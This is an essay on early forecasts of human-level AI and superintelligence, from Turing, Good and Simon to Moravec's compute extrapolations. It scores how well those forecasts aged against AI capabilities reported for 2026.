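# Early Forecasts of Machine Superintelligence: Which Aged Well and Why

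## What the old forecasts claimed and how they can be scored

Since 1950, mathematicians, engineers and at least one novelist have tried to predict when machines will match human intelligence and what will happen once they surpass it. A timeline forecast is a claim about when a given level of AI will arrive. It usually concerns human-level AI, a machine that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do. Some forecasters looked further ahead to superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good called this an "ultraintelligent machine". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities,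 such a machine could design better ones. He used the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid progress that would follow. Later writers preferred the word "singularity" for the change they expected superhuman intelligence to bring, though their definitions varied.

Most of the early deadlines have now passed, and AI has become strong enough to show roughly what the forecasters got right. So it makes sense to ask whether anyone had a method that worked, or whether some of them were lucky. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, and Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts, cover most of the main forecasters:

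- Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, expected in 1950 that by 2000 a machine would pass for human about 30% of the time in typed conversation, the Turing test.
- Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.
- Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that a generation would be enough to solve most of the problem.
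- Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, worked out dates from the computing power of the brain and the growth of computer power.
- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave a range in 1993: 2005 to 2030.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, has long held that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, inferred from the timing of past economic revolutions that another was due.

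There were also surveys, beginning with a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972.

### Three styles of reasoning

Moravec's method, compute extrapolation, was to project when computing power would reach a level thought sufficient for intelligence, often an estimate for the human brain, and use that year as the forecast. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were based on extrapolating computing power.

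An insight-based forecast depends on how many new ideas are missing and how hard they are to find. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He said this would take five to 500 years. An analogy-based forecast treats AI as one case of a wider pattern, as Hanson did when he placed it in a series with the farming and industrial revolutions.

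Armstrong and Sotala drew a related distinction between grind and insight. People predict grind tolerably well. Studios miss the release dates they announce for video games, but seldom absurdly, and the efforts of thousands of chip engineers average out to a smooth curve. Insight is harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove such a conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala guessed from the problem's age that a proof was probably not close, but they wrote that such a guess, even where it is possible, needs much wider error bars than a forecast of grind. AI was harder still to predict, because the Riemann hypothesis at least has a clear statement, whereas nobody could list the insights that AI still lacked.

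### A trend, a premise and a date

A compute extrapolation contains three claims, and each needs its own grade. The first is a trend, usually in price-performance, which is the number of computing operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The second is the assumption that intelligent software will follow soon after sufficient hardware exists. The third is the predicted date.

These parts are scored separately because their errors can cancel. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every year, and a forecaster overestimates the computing power that intelligence requires by a factor of 1,000. That is about ten doublings, so the predicted date is ten years too late. Suppose the forecaster also assumes that software arrives together with the hardware, when it actually takes ten years longer. This second error makes the date ten years too early, so the forecast gets the year right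 even though its method is unreliable. A forecaster can also get the trend and the premise about right but miss the year because of one poor estimate of the brain's computing power.

The trend also tends to make the rest of the argument seem better supported than it is. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades, but even a perfect record of predicting chip progress would not by itself support a forecast about AI. Armstrong and Sotala objected to arguments of the form "Moore's law hence AI" because they work only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, and forecasters often skipped that step.

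Many forecasts contain fewer than three claims. McCarthy offered no trend. Armstrong and Sotala classed Good's 1962 forecast among those based simply on the forecaster's feelings, which leaves little to grade except the date. Hanson's trend is the spacing of past revolutions, and the premise to test is that AI belongs in the series. Other claims have no date. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Turing's 1951 remark that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing was forecasting what would follow human-level AI, so the passing of any particular year can't prove him wrong.

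### What a failed forecast costs

The wording of a forecast greatly affects its score. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is easy to score in principle because it specifies an event and a year, but much depends on who the judges are and how long they talk to the machine. McCarthy's range excludes only the years before 1982 and after 2477, so it is almost impossible to prove wrong and gives the reader very little information. Turing's 30% is part of the event he described, though it is easy to misread as his confidence in the forecast.

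The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast given as a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each one.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
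|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

In the best-known sentence in this literature, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but scoring his forecast is difficult because he gave no number and his phrase covers everything above 50%. If he meant 55%, the penalty is 0.55², or about 0.30, but if he meant 95%, it is about 0.90, roughly three times as large.

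Good's score of 0.30 is barely worse than a coin-flipper's, which is fair because one failed forecast at 55% is weak evidence of poor calibration. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 55% will still be wrong 45% of the time. An optimist whose confident claims come true only 20% of the time will be wrong 80% of the time. One failure therefore favors the hypothesis that Good was such an optimist by 80 to 45, or less than two to one. Had he said 95%, a calibrated forecaster would have failed only 5% of the time, and the same failure would favor the optimist hypothesis by sixteen to one. A longer record would help, but Good's other dates were for much the same machine, and if it is late for one it will probably be late for the rest, so they are nowhere near independent trials.

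The Brier score also does not measure how many years a forecast missed by. Good would have received the same score whether the machine was built in January 2001 or in 2100. A scorer therefore needs to record the error in years separately and compare it with how far ahead the forecaster was looking, because a six-year error is respectable over four decades but makes a five-year forecast useless.

Recent forecasts are easier to score, though still not easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast of the longest software task, measured in hours of human work, that an AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 and her 80th percentile 40. Within seven weeks the best measurement had risen from about five hours to about twelve, and she already thought her numbers much too conservative.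 But even a forecast this specific is hard to score when the measurement is so rough. The 95% confidence interval around the twelve-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the band she had forecast.

### Hazards of marking afterwards

Hindsight is the hardest problem to correct by scoring old forecasts carefully. Muehlhauser read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the AI methods of the time and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that he would have found it compelling in 1965, but admitted that he could never know what it was like to read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years went. Anyone scoring Moravec's forecasts today has the same problem, because it is hard to forget that very large computers did turn out to matter.

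Differing definitions cause a less obvious problem. To compare forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint of any range and rounding down. If someone had dated only superintelligence, or only some partial form of AI, they used that date unchanged. This method is sensible for graphing forecasts but poor for judging individual forecasters. For example, the midpoint rule turns McCarthy's range of five to 500 years into 2229, a year he never named.

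A history assembled from memorable quotations will make the whole field look more foolish than it was. The most famous prediction of 1970, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a *Life* magazine article that attributed it to Minsky, who denied having said it. Most early AI papers contained no forecast at all. Muehlhauser thought it possible that many researchers were skeptical and had less reason to write about it.

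Some deadlines also remain open, including Kurzweil's 2029 and the far end of Vinge's range, so any score for them is provisional. A claim that something will happen "by 2029" can be confirmed early but can't be refuted until the deadline passes, so a count taken before then favors optimistic forecasts. For decades the bias was in the opposite direction, because human-level AI did not exist and the only timeline forecasts whose deadlines had passed were failures.

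### What AI can do in December 2026

Research mathematics is the clearest case. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Within days, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalized and verified the proof.

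The standard measure of AI performance on long software tasks is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve relating an AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can run. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rose between two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty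 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Benchmark tasks that add up to a work week also differ from a week of someone's job. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained and automatically checkable, and that its human timings come from people with little background on the task, closer to new hires than to experienced staff. Models perform worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest version of this criticism. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, he calculates that horizons inferred from benchmarks, at 80% reliability, are 33 times too long for OpenAI's own tasks and 41 times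 too long for Google's. The exact multiples are somewhat doubtful because they depend on converting one index of ability into another, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. They also leave out Anthropic, which has published less and may be ahead. But the direction agrees with what METR and Epoch found.

AI research is the most important field for judging Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data. Its main finding, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably explains most of the change. Outsiders cannot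 check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A small experiment also suggests acceleration. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a training script took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

AI that speeds up research is still some way from doing all of it. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Models seem weakest at judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and the new tasks included designing an evaluation that METR's own staff would want to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated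 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the AI designs useful, although the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above".

Language models have few demonstrated results in physical work. Some proposed tests of general intelligence require a body. In Steve Wozniak's, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The results that AGI Society collects for Astra cover reasoning, computer use, science and office work, but no physical tasks. This gap counts against forecasts like Simon's, which covered "any work that a man can do", but not against human-level AI when the term means intellectual work.

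Informed people disagree about whether human-level AI, which the industry calls "AGI", has arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced in September that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so. AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Definitions differ considerably. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, as 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

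People disagree partly over whether "general" means broad or good. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who says AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could attempt almost anything, however badly. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies adopted the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. His objection is about how a machine learns, which scores on finished tasks don't measure.

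The disagreement matters less for scoring old forecasts than it might seem. AI now does a large share of checkable intellectual work at least as well as experts, but it does not yet do the whole of a skilled person's job. A forecaster who predicted human-level AI for a year close to 2026 was therefore about right on a lenient reading, while on a strict reading the prediction has not yet come true. A forecaster who named 1980 or 2000 was wrong on either reading. No machine is yet far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so every deadline for superintelligence that has passed was too early. Good's intelligence explosion is harder to score, because machines have begun to speed up the design of better machines, as he expected, but people still do part of the work.

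## The 1950s and 1960s: Turing, Simon, Minsky and Good

The oldest of these forecasts is also one of the most precise. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage could be programmed to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. An interrogator who was only guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could meet Turing's standard and still be noticeably worse than a person.

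Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. In 2000, people who did so could still expect disagreement.

### Enough memory but no program

Turing based the storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned toward the low end, and he thought that most of the brain's store held visual impressions and that the higher kinds of thinking used very little of it. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. The Manchester computer of the time held only about 165,000 digits, but he considered 10⁷ practicable with existing techniques. Reaching 10⁹ would then take a hundredfold increase in fifty years, which engineers achieved easily. 10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer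 had a disk many times that size.

The program was more than twenty years late. Nothing available in 2000 could reliably pass for a person through five minutes of open questioning, and language models began to do so in experiments only in the 2020s. Turing correctly called the problem "mainly one of programming", but his estimate of the labor was very rough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would write about a billion (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹), provided they threw nothing away. He assumed the fifty years and calculated the number of programmers, so he never derived the date. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

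Turing was badly wrong about speed. He thought computers would probably not need to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. A language model may do ten billion arithmetic operations for each word it writes. At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of a 1950 machine, one word would take almost four months. Such models also take up far more than 125 megabytes. Someone may yet find a program that works within Turing's limits, but so far he looks right about how much memory engineers would supply and wrong about how much computing the game would take.

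The part of the paper that has aged best is Turing's suggestion that, instead of writing the whole program by hand, people could build a simple machine, something like a child's mind, and educate it. He expected its teacher to be largely unaware of what was happening inside it. He also noticed that rewards and punishments carry too little information to teach much by themselves, so the machine would need other channels, such as instructions in a language. Today's language models learn most of what they know from text and are later trained with rewards, and their makers only partly understand their inner workings. Turing had the right general method some seventy years early, but he couldn't use it to work out how long the method would take to succeed.

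### Promises from small problems

By the late 1950s the optimists could point to working programs. The Logic Theorist, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Their General Problem Solver solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river safely. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former champion of Connecticut.

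In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. The following year he and his colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from programs that already existed.

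In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared such claims with the results. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program found a proof about isosceles triangles that a reviewer admired as new, though it dates from about 300 AD. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but three years later they were not. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

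The extrapolation failed because the difficulty of these problems grows much faster than their size. If each chess player has 30 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 30⁴ positions, or 810,000. Looking eight moves ahead means considering 30⁸, about 656 billion. Doubling the depth squares the work, so a program that handles a small board or a short proof may be far from handling a larger board or a longer proof. Checkers was easier because captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, which left Samuel's program far fewer possibilities to examine.

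Machine translation followed much the same pattern. Looking words up in a mechanical dictionary worked almost at once, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years on the rest of the problem. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed the field, concluded that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard.

Early researchers expected their results to generalize because, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. If so, progress in chess would have carried over to other tasks. But the program that beat the world champion in 1997 could do little except play chess.

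### Any work, within a generation

Simon made his broadest claim in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the claim to 1965, when he republished it in a book, but it was wrong whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, serving people face to face and solving some unfamiliar kinds of problem.

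That reading is probably too favorable to Simon. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people could keep some jobs even if machines could do every job, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave him the typing. Simon himself distinguished between what machines could do technologically and what people would do economically. The technological claim was false in 1980 and, since it covers manual work, it is still false. His list of jobs for people has held up better, because AI has still achieved the least in work done in rough physical surroundings.

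Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, at 33, he said machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and he died in 2016. In 1967 he forecast that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", which means by the 1990s if a generation is 25 or 30 years. Machines of the 1990s could do very little of what people do with their minds, so this forecast was wrong by decades.

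The famous 1970 quotation is harder to attribute to Minsky. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would then educate itself and reach genius level in a few months. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up".

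Errors in the rest of the article support him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment the robot could work on the moon for months without instructions, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the team never demonstrated anything to Darrach because they were changing computers throughout his visit. A deadline of eight years or less also fits badly with what Minsky had published three years earlier.

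Minsky's memory is not conclusive either. He recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that success would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981. It is fairest to score him on the 1967 sentence, which he certainly wrote. Darrach also reported that many other researchers said they would need 15 years, but this deserves little weight, especially as AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* describes a 1972 poll in which many computer scientists expected a much longer wait.

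### Good's argument

Good gave both a date and an argument, and the argument has aged much better. His 1965 paper began by asserting that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. A machine far better than people at every intellectual activity, including design, should be able to design a better machine than the one people had built. That machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that people would never need to invent anything again.

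Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this conclusion often omit its condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good therefore forecast a danger as well as a benefit. Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In 1998 Good wrote that he suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

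The weak point in Good's argument is the assumption that successive redesigns would keep producing large gains. If every redesign made the machine 50% more capable, ten redesigns would make it about 58 times as capable. But if the first redesign added 50% and each later one added half the percentage of the one before, the machine would never reach two and a half times its original capability. Good's definition guarantees a first improvement but doesn't determine how large the later ones would be.

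Turing had raised a similar problem in 1950, but as a question. He compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, while in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. If each idea leads on average to *k* further ideas, and *k* is less than one, a single idea produces an average of 1/(1 − *k*) ideas in total, counting itself, or two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When *k* is one or more, the expected total has no limit. Turing thought most human minds were below this critical point and asked whether a machine could be above it. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that machine design would stay above it, but he did not show this.

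Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would start an intelligence explosion. His argument does not depend on when the machine is built, and over eleven years he attached it to several dates. Refuting this conditional claim would require a machine that met his definition and then failed to start an explosion, and no machine yet meets the definition. The argument also does not cover a period like 2026, when AI speeds up AI research without being far better than the best researchers at all of it.

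### Good's dates

| Year of forecast | What Good was dating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | more probable than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

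Good's 1959 estimate was more cautious than it looks, because it applied only if someone built the artificial brain within a hundred years. He called that "odds on", so he allowed a substantial chance that nobody would do so before 2059. His central date moved from 1979 in the 1959 estimate to 1994 in the 1970 one, though he also changed his description of the machine. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested forming an association to deal with the dangers. The latest date in his 1970 range, 2004, passed more than twenty years ago.

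In 1962, Good came closest to explaining a forecast date. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. Good inferred that the hard part would be matching the potential intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play checkers. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He put the cost at about $50 million to $5 billion.

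Good interpreted early successes better than Simon did, because he did not treat skill at board games as a sign that general intelligence was close. But no machine yet had a lizard's abilities, Good had no estimate of how quickly researchers were approaching that stage, and he offered 1978 only "for what it is worth". He also got the order of the stages wrong. AI can now do research mathematics but still has few of a lizard's physical skills.

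Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, drew on a theory of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that neurons that fire together strengthen their connections and so form groups, which he called cell assemblies. Good modified this into a theory of "subassemblies", smaller groups that combine to make up an assembly, and used them to explain memory, meaning and recall. He thought an intelligent machine would have to represent meaning in some physical form, partly because this makes long-term recall more efficient.

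The theory led him to a good guess about what kind of machine would be needed. He expected computer components to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, yet thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would still have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. In 1960, IBM had asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognize simple visual patterns. He came to think that neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks running on large numbers of processors in parallel. But he could not work out from a theory of memory how many years of research remained, and his dates all seem to rest only on his own judgment.

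### Dreyfus's rival forecast

Dreyfus is best known as a critic, but he also made forecasts. He sorted intellectual activities into four kinds according to how far digital computers could handle them, but gave no dates.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | simple mazes, word-by-word translation | computers can do it | correct |
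| Simple formal problems | checkers, reading a typed page | computers can do it | correct |
| Complex formal problems | chess, Go | only to a small extent | wrong: programs beat the best human players |
| Problems without fixed rules | riddles, translation in context, recognizing distorted patterns | computers cannot do it | wrong: neural networks do all three |

Dreyfus's reasons concerned three human abilities. People can take account of things at the edge of their attention, as when a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece. They can see which features of a problem are essential. They can also leave a word or a situation partly ambiguous, making it only as definite as the task requires. His example of a problem without fixed rules was betting on horses, where a jockey's quarrel with the owner or a horse's allergy to goldenrod might decide the race. A program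 that tried to check every such fact would never finish, and one that used a fixed list would sometimes miss the fact that mattered.

This was a strong objection to symbolic AI, the approach in which programmers write down facts and rules for manipulating symbols. Nobody managed to list everything that might be relevant to an everyday problem. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, most researchers had begun to accept by the early to mid-1970s that human-level AI would be much harder than they had thought. The commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems, which worked in fields narrow enough that programmers could list what was relevant.

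Dreyfus's clearest mistake was about chess. He argued that counting through possible moves could take a program only so far, and that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a very fast version of that method. On chess, Seymour Papert of MIT was right when he replied in the 1960s, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none would work.

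Whether Dreyfus was right about language and vision depends partly on what he meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser thinks he usually meant one running symbolic programs, and there is evidence for this. Dreyfus wrote that major progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing example. He also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had imagined a machine that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities and whose parts had no simple, separate jobs. This is a fair description of a neural network. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished researchers who manipulated symbols from those who tried to simulate neurons.

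Dreyfus's forecast was right about the programs of his time but wrong about the limits of the computer. In 1965 he argued that a digital computer lacks tolerance for ambiguity "by definition", yet digital computers now translate and recognize faces. He considered simulating the brain but dismissed it as impractical, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He did not foresee that a network only loosely like the brain, learning from examples on ordinary hardware, might be enough.

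Besides predicting failure, Dreyfus identified tasks that computers would manage and explained why success at those tasks would not carry over to the rest. For about thirty years, that was a better guide than anything Simon or Minsky had published. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* objected that Dreyfus was a "baseline predictor" who always gave the same answer, so he deserved no credit for being right while AI was failing. That objection would be fair if he had only predicted failure.

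### Progress without a measure of distance

None of the optimists had a measured trend in program performance. The closest thing was Dreyfus's unkind summary of computer chess, that after nine years of work programs still played badly, though on a board of 64 squares instead of 36. A yearly record of program performance would at least have shown whether the early pace was continuing.

They also had no estimate of how much remained to be done. Turing estimated the storage needed and Good estimated the cost, but neither had an estimate for the ideas still missing. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. When Minsky offered to bet at a 1961 panel discussion that the IBM 704, a 1950s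 computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait.

People made little use of the chances they had to check forecasts along the way. Gelernter's forecast came due in 1963. Another researcher had promised a machine that could read a whole page at a glance by 1959, and it had not appeared. Simon's ten-year forecasts came due in 1967, and Dreyfus suggested that the field meet that November to compare them with reality. That same year, Minsky published his forecast of success within a generation.

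It is less clear that a sensible outsider would have seen this at the time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged that the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which brought the field's founders together, would have seemed the most reliable guide available. They thought that, by any reasonable measure, the founders should have been better forecasters of AI than a philosopher from outside the field. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists, he might well have believed them, but that after more than 40 hours of reading he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. By 1965, though, anyone who had written down the short-range forecasts and their dates could see, without special expertise, that they had failed.

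## Moravec, 1976 to 1998: dates from brain size and computer prices

In the 1970s, Hans Moravec proposed a measure of how far AI still had to go, which the optimists of the 1960s had lacked. He was a graduate student at Stanford, trying to make a cart with a television camera steer around obstacles. His program took several minutes to process each picture, so he could wait hours to find out whether a change had helped. He concluded that AI needed about a million times more computing power. Nobody could predict when a missing idea would arrive, but the price of computing had been falling steadily for decades, so he could estimate when the shortage would end.

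### Raw power against clever programs

Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) compared AI research with early aviation. Birds and insects showed that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines needed nearly perfect wings. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and engineers could then improve the wings by experimenting with bad airplanes. In the same way, researchers with fast computers could try the crude methods they already had and improve the ones that worked.

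In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec estimated in two ways how far computers fell short of the brain. For vision, he assumed that the eye handles ten images a second and that the visual cortex applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each one, for a total of 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation on an image of a million points, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. For the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, or 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10 managed at most about 10 million. The ratio is four million, which he described as about a million.

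Moravec then estimated the cost of the missing computing power. A machine slightly weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in large quantities, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. Electronic switches had become ten times cheaper every five years, and he expected the new mass market for microprocessors to cut prices a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. At that rate, $1 million would buy enough computing power to match a person by the late 1980s.

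John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, was not convinced. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and that the ideas of the time might fail even on machines a billion times faster. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

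McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own numbers. Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the speed to run them. If so, they could already run one slowly on existing computers. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should be able to fully interpret a single image in less than two days, and a newer model in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, but no such demonstration existed.

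This was a strong reply to the claim that AI lacked only computing power. It was weaker against the aviation argument, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture can't test hundreds of programs to find one that works. Moravec made both claims in the same essay, but only the aviation argument has held up, since researchers did need new ideas and faster machines helped to find them.

### The retina calculation

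Moravec gave the mature version of the estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did a similar job. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibers. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
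2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.
4. Machines that do human work make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which Moravec took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain". The price trend would put 100 million MIPS in cheap machines in the 2020s.

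Each step is approximate. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. If it were a full centimeter square, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimeters, and a 1,500-cubic-centimeter brain would be only 30,000 times as large. The bigger uncertainty is whether the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina.

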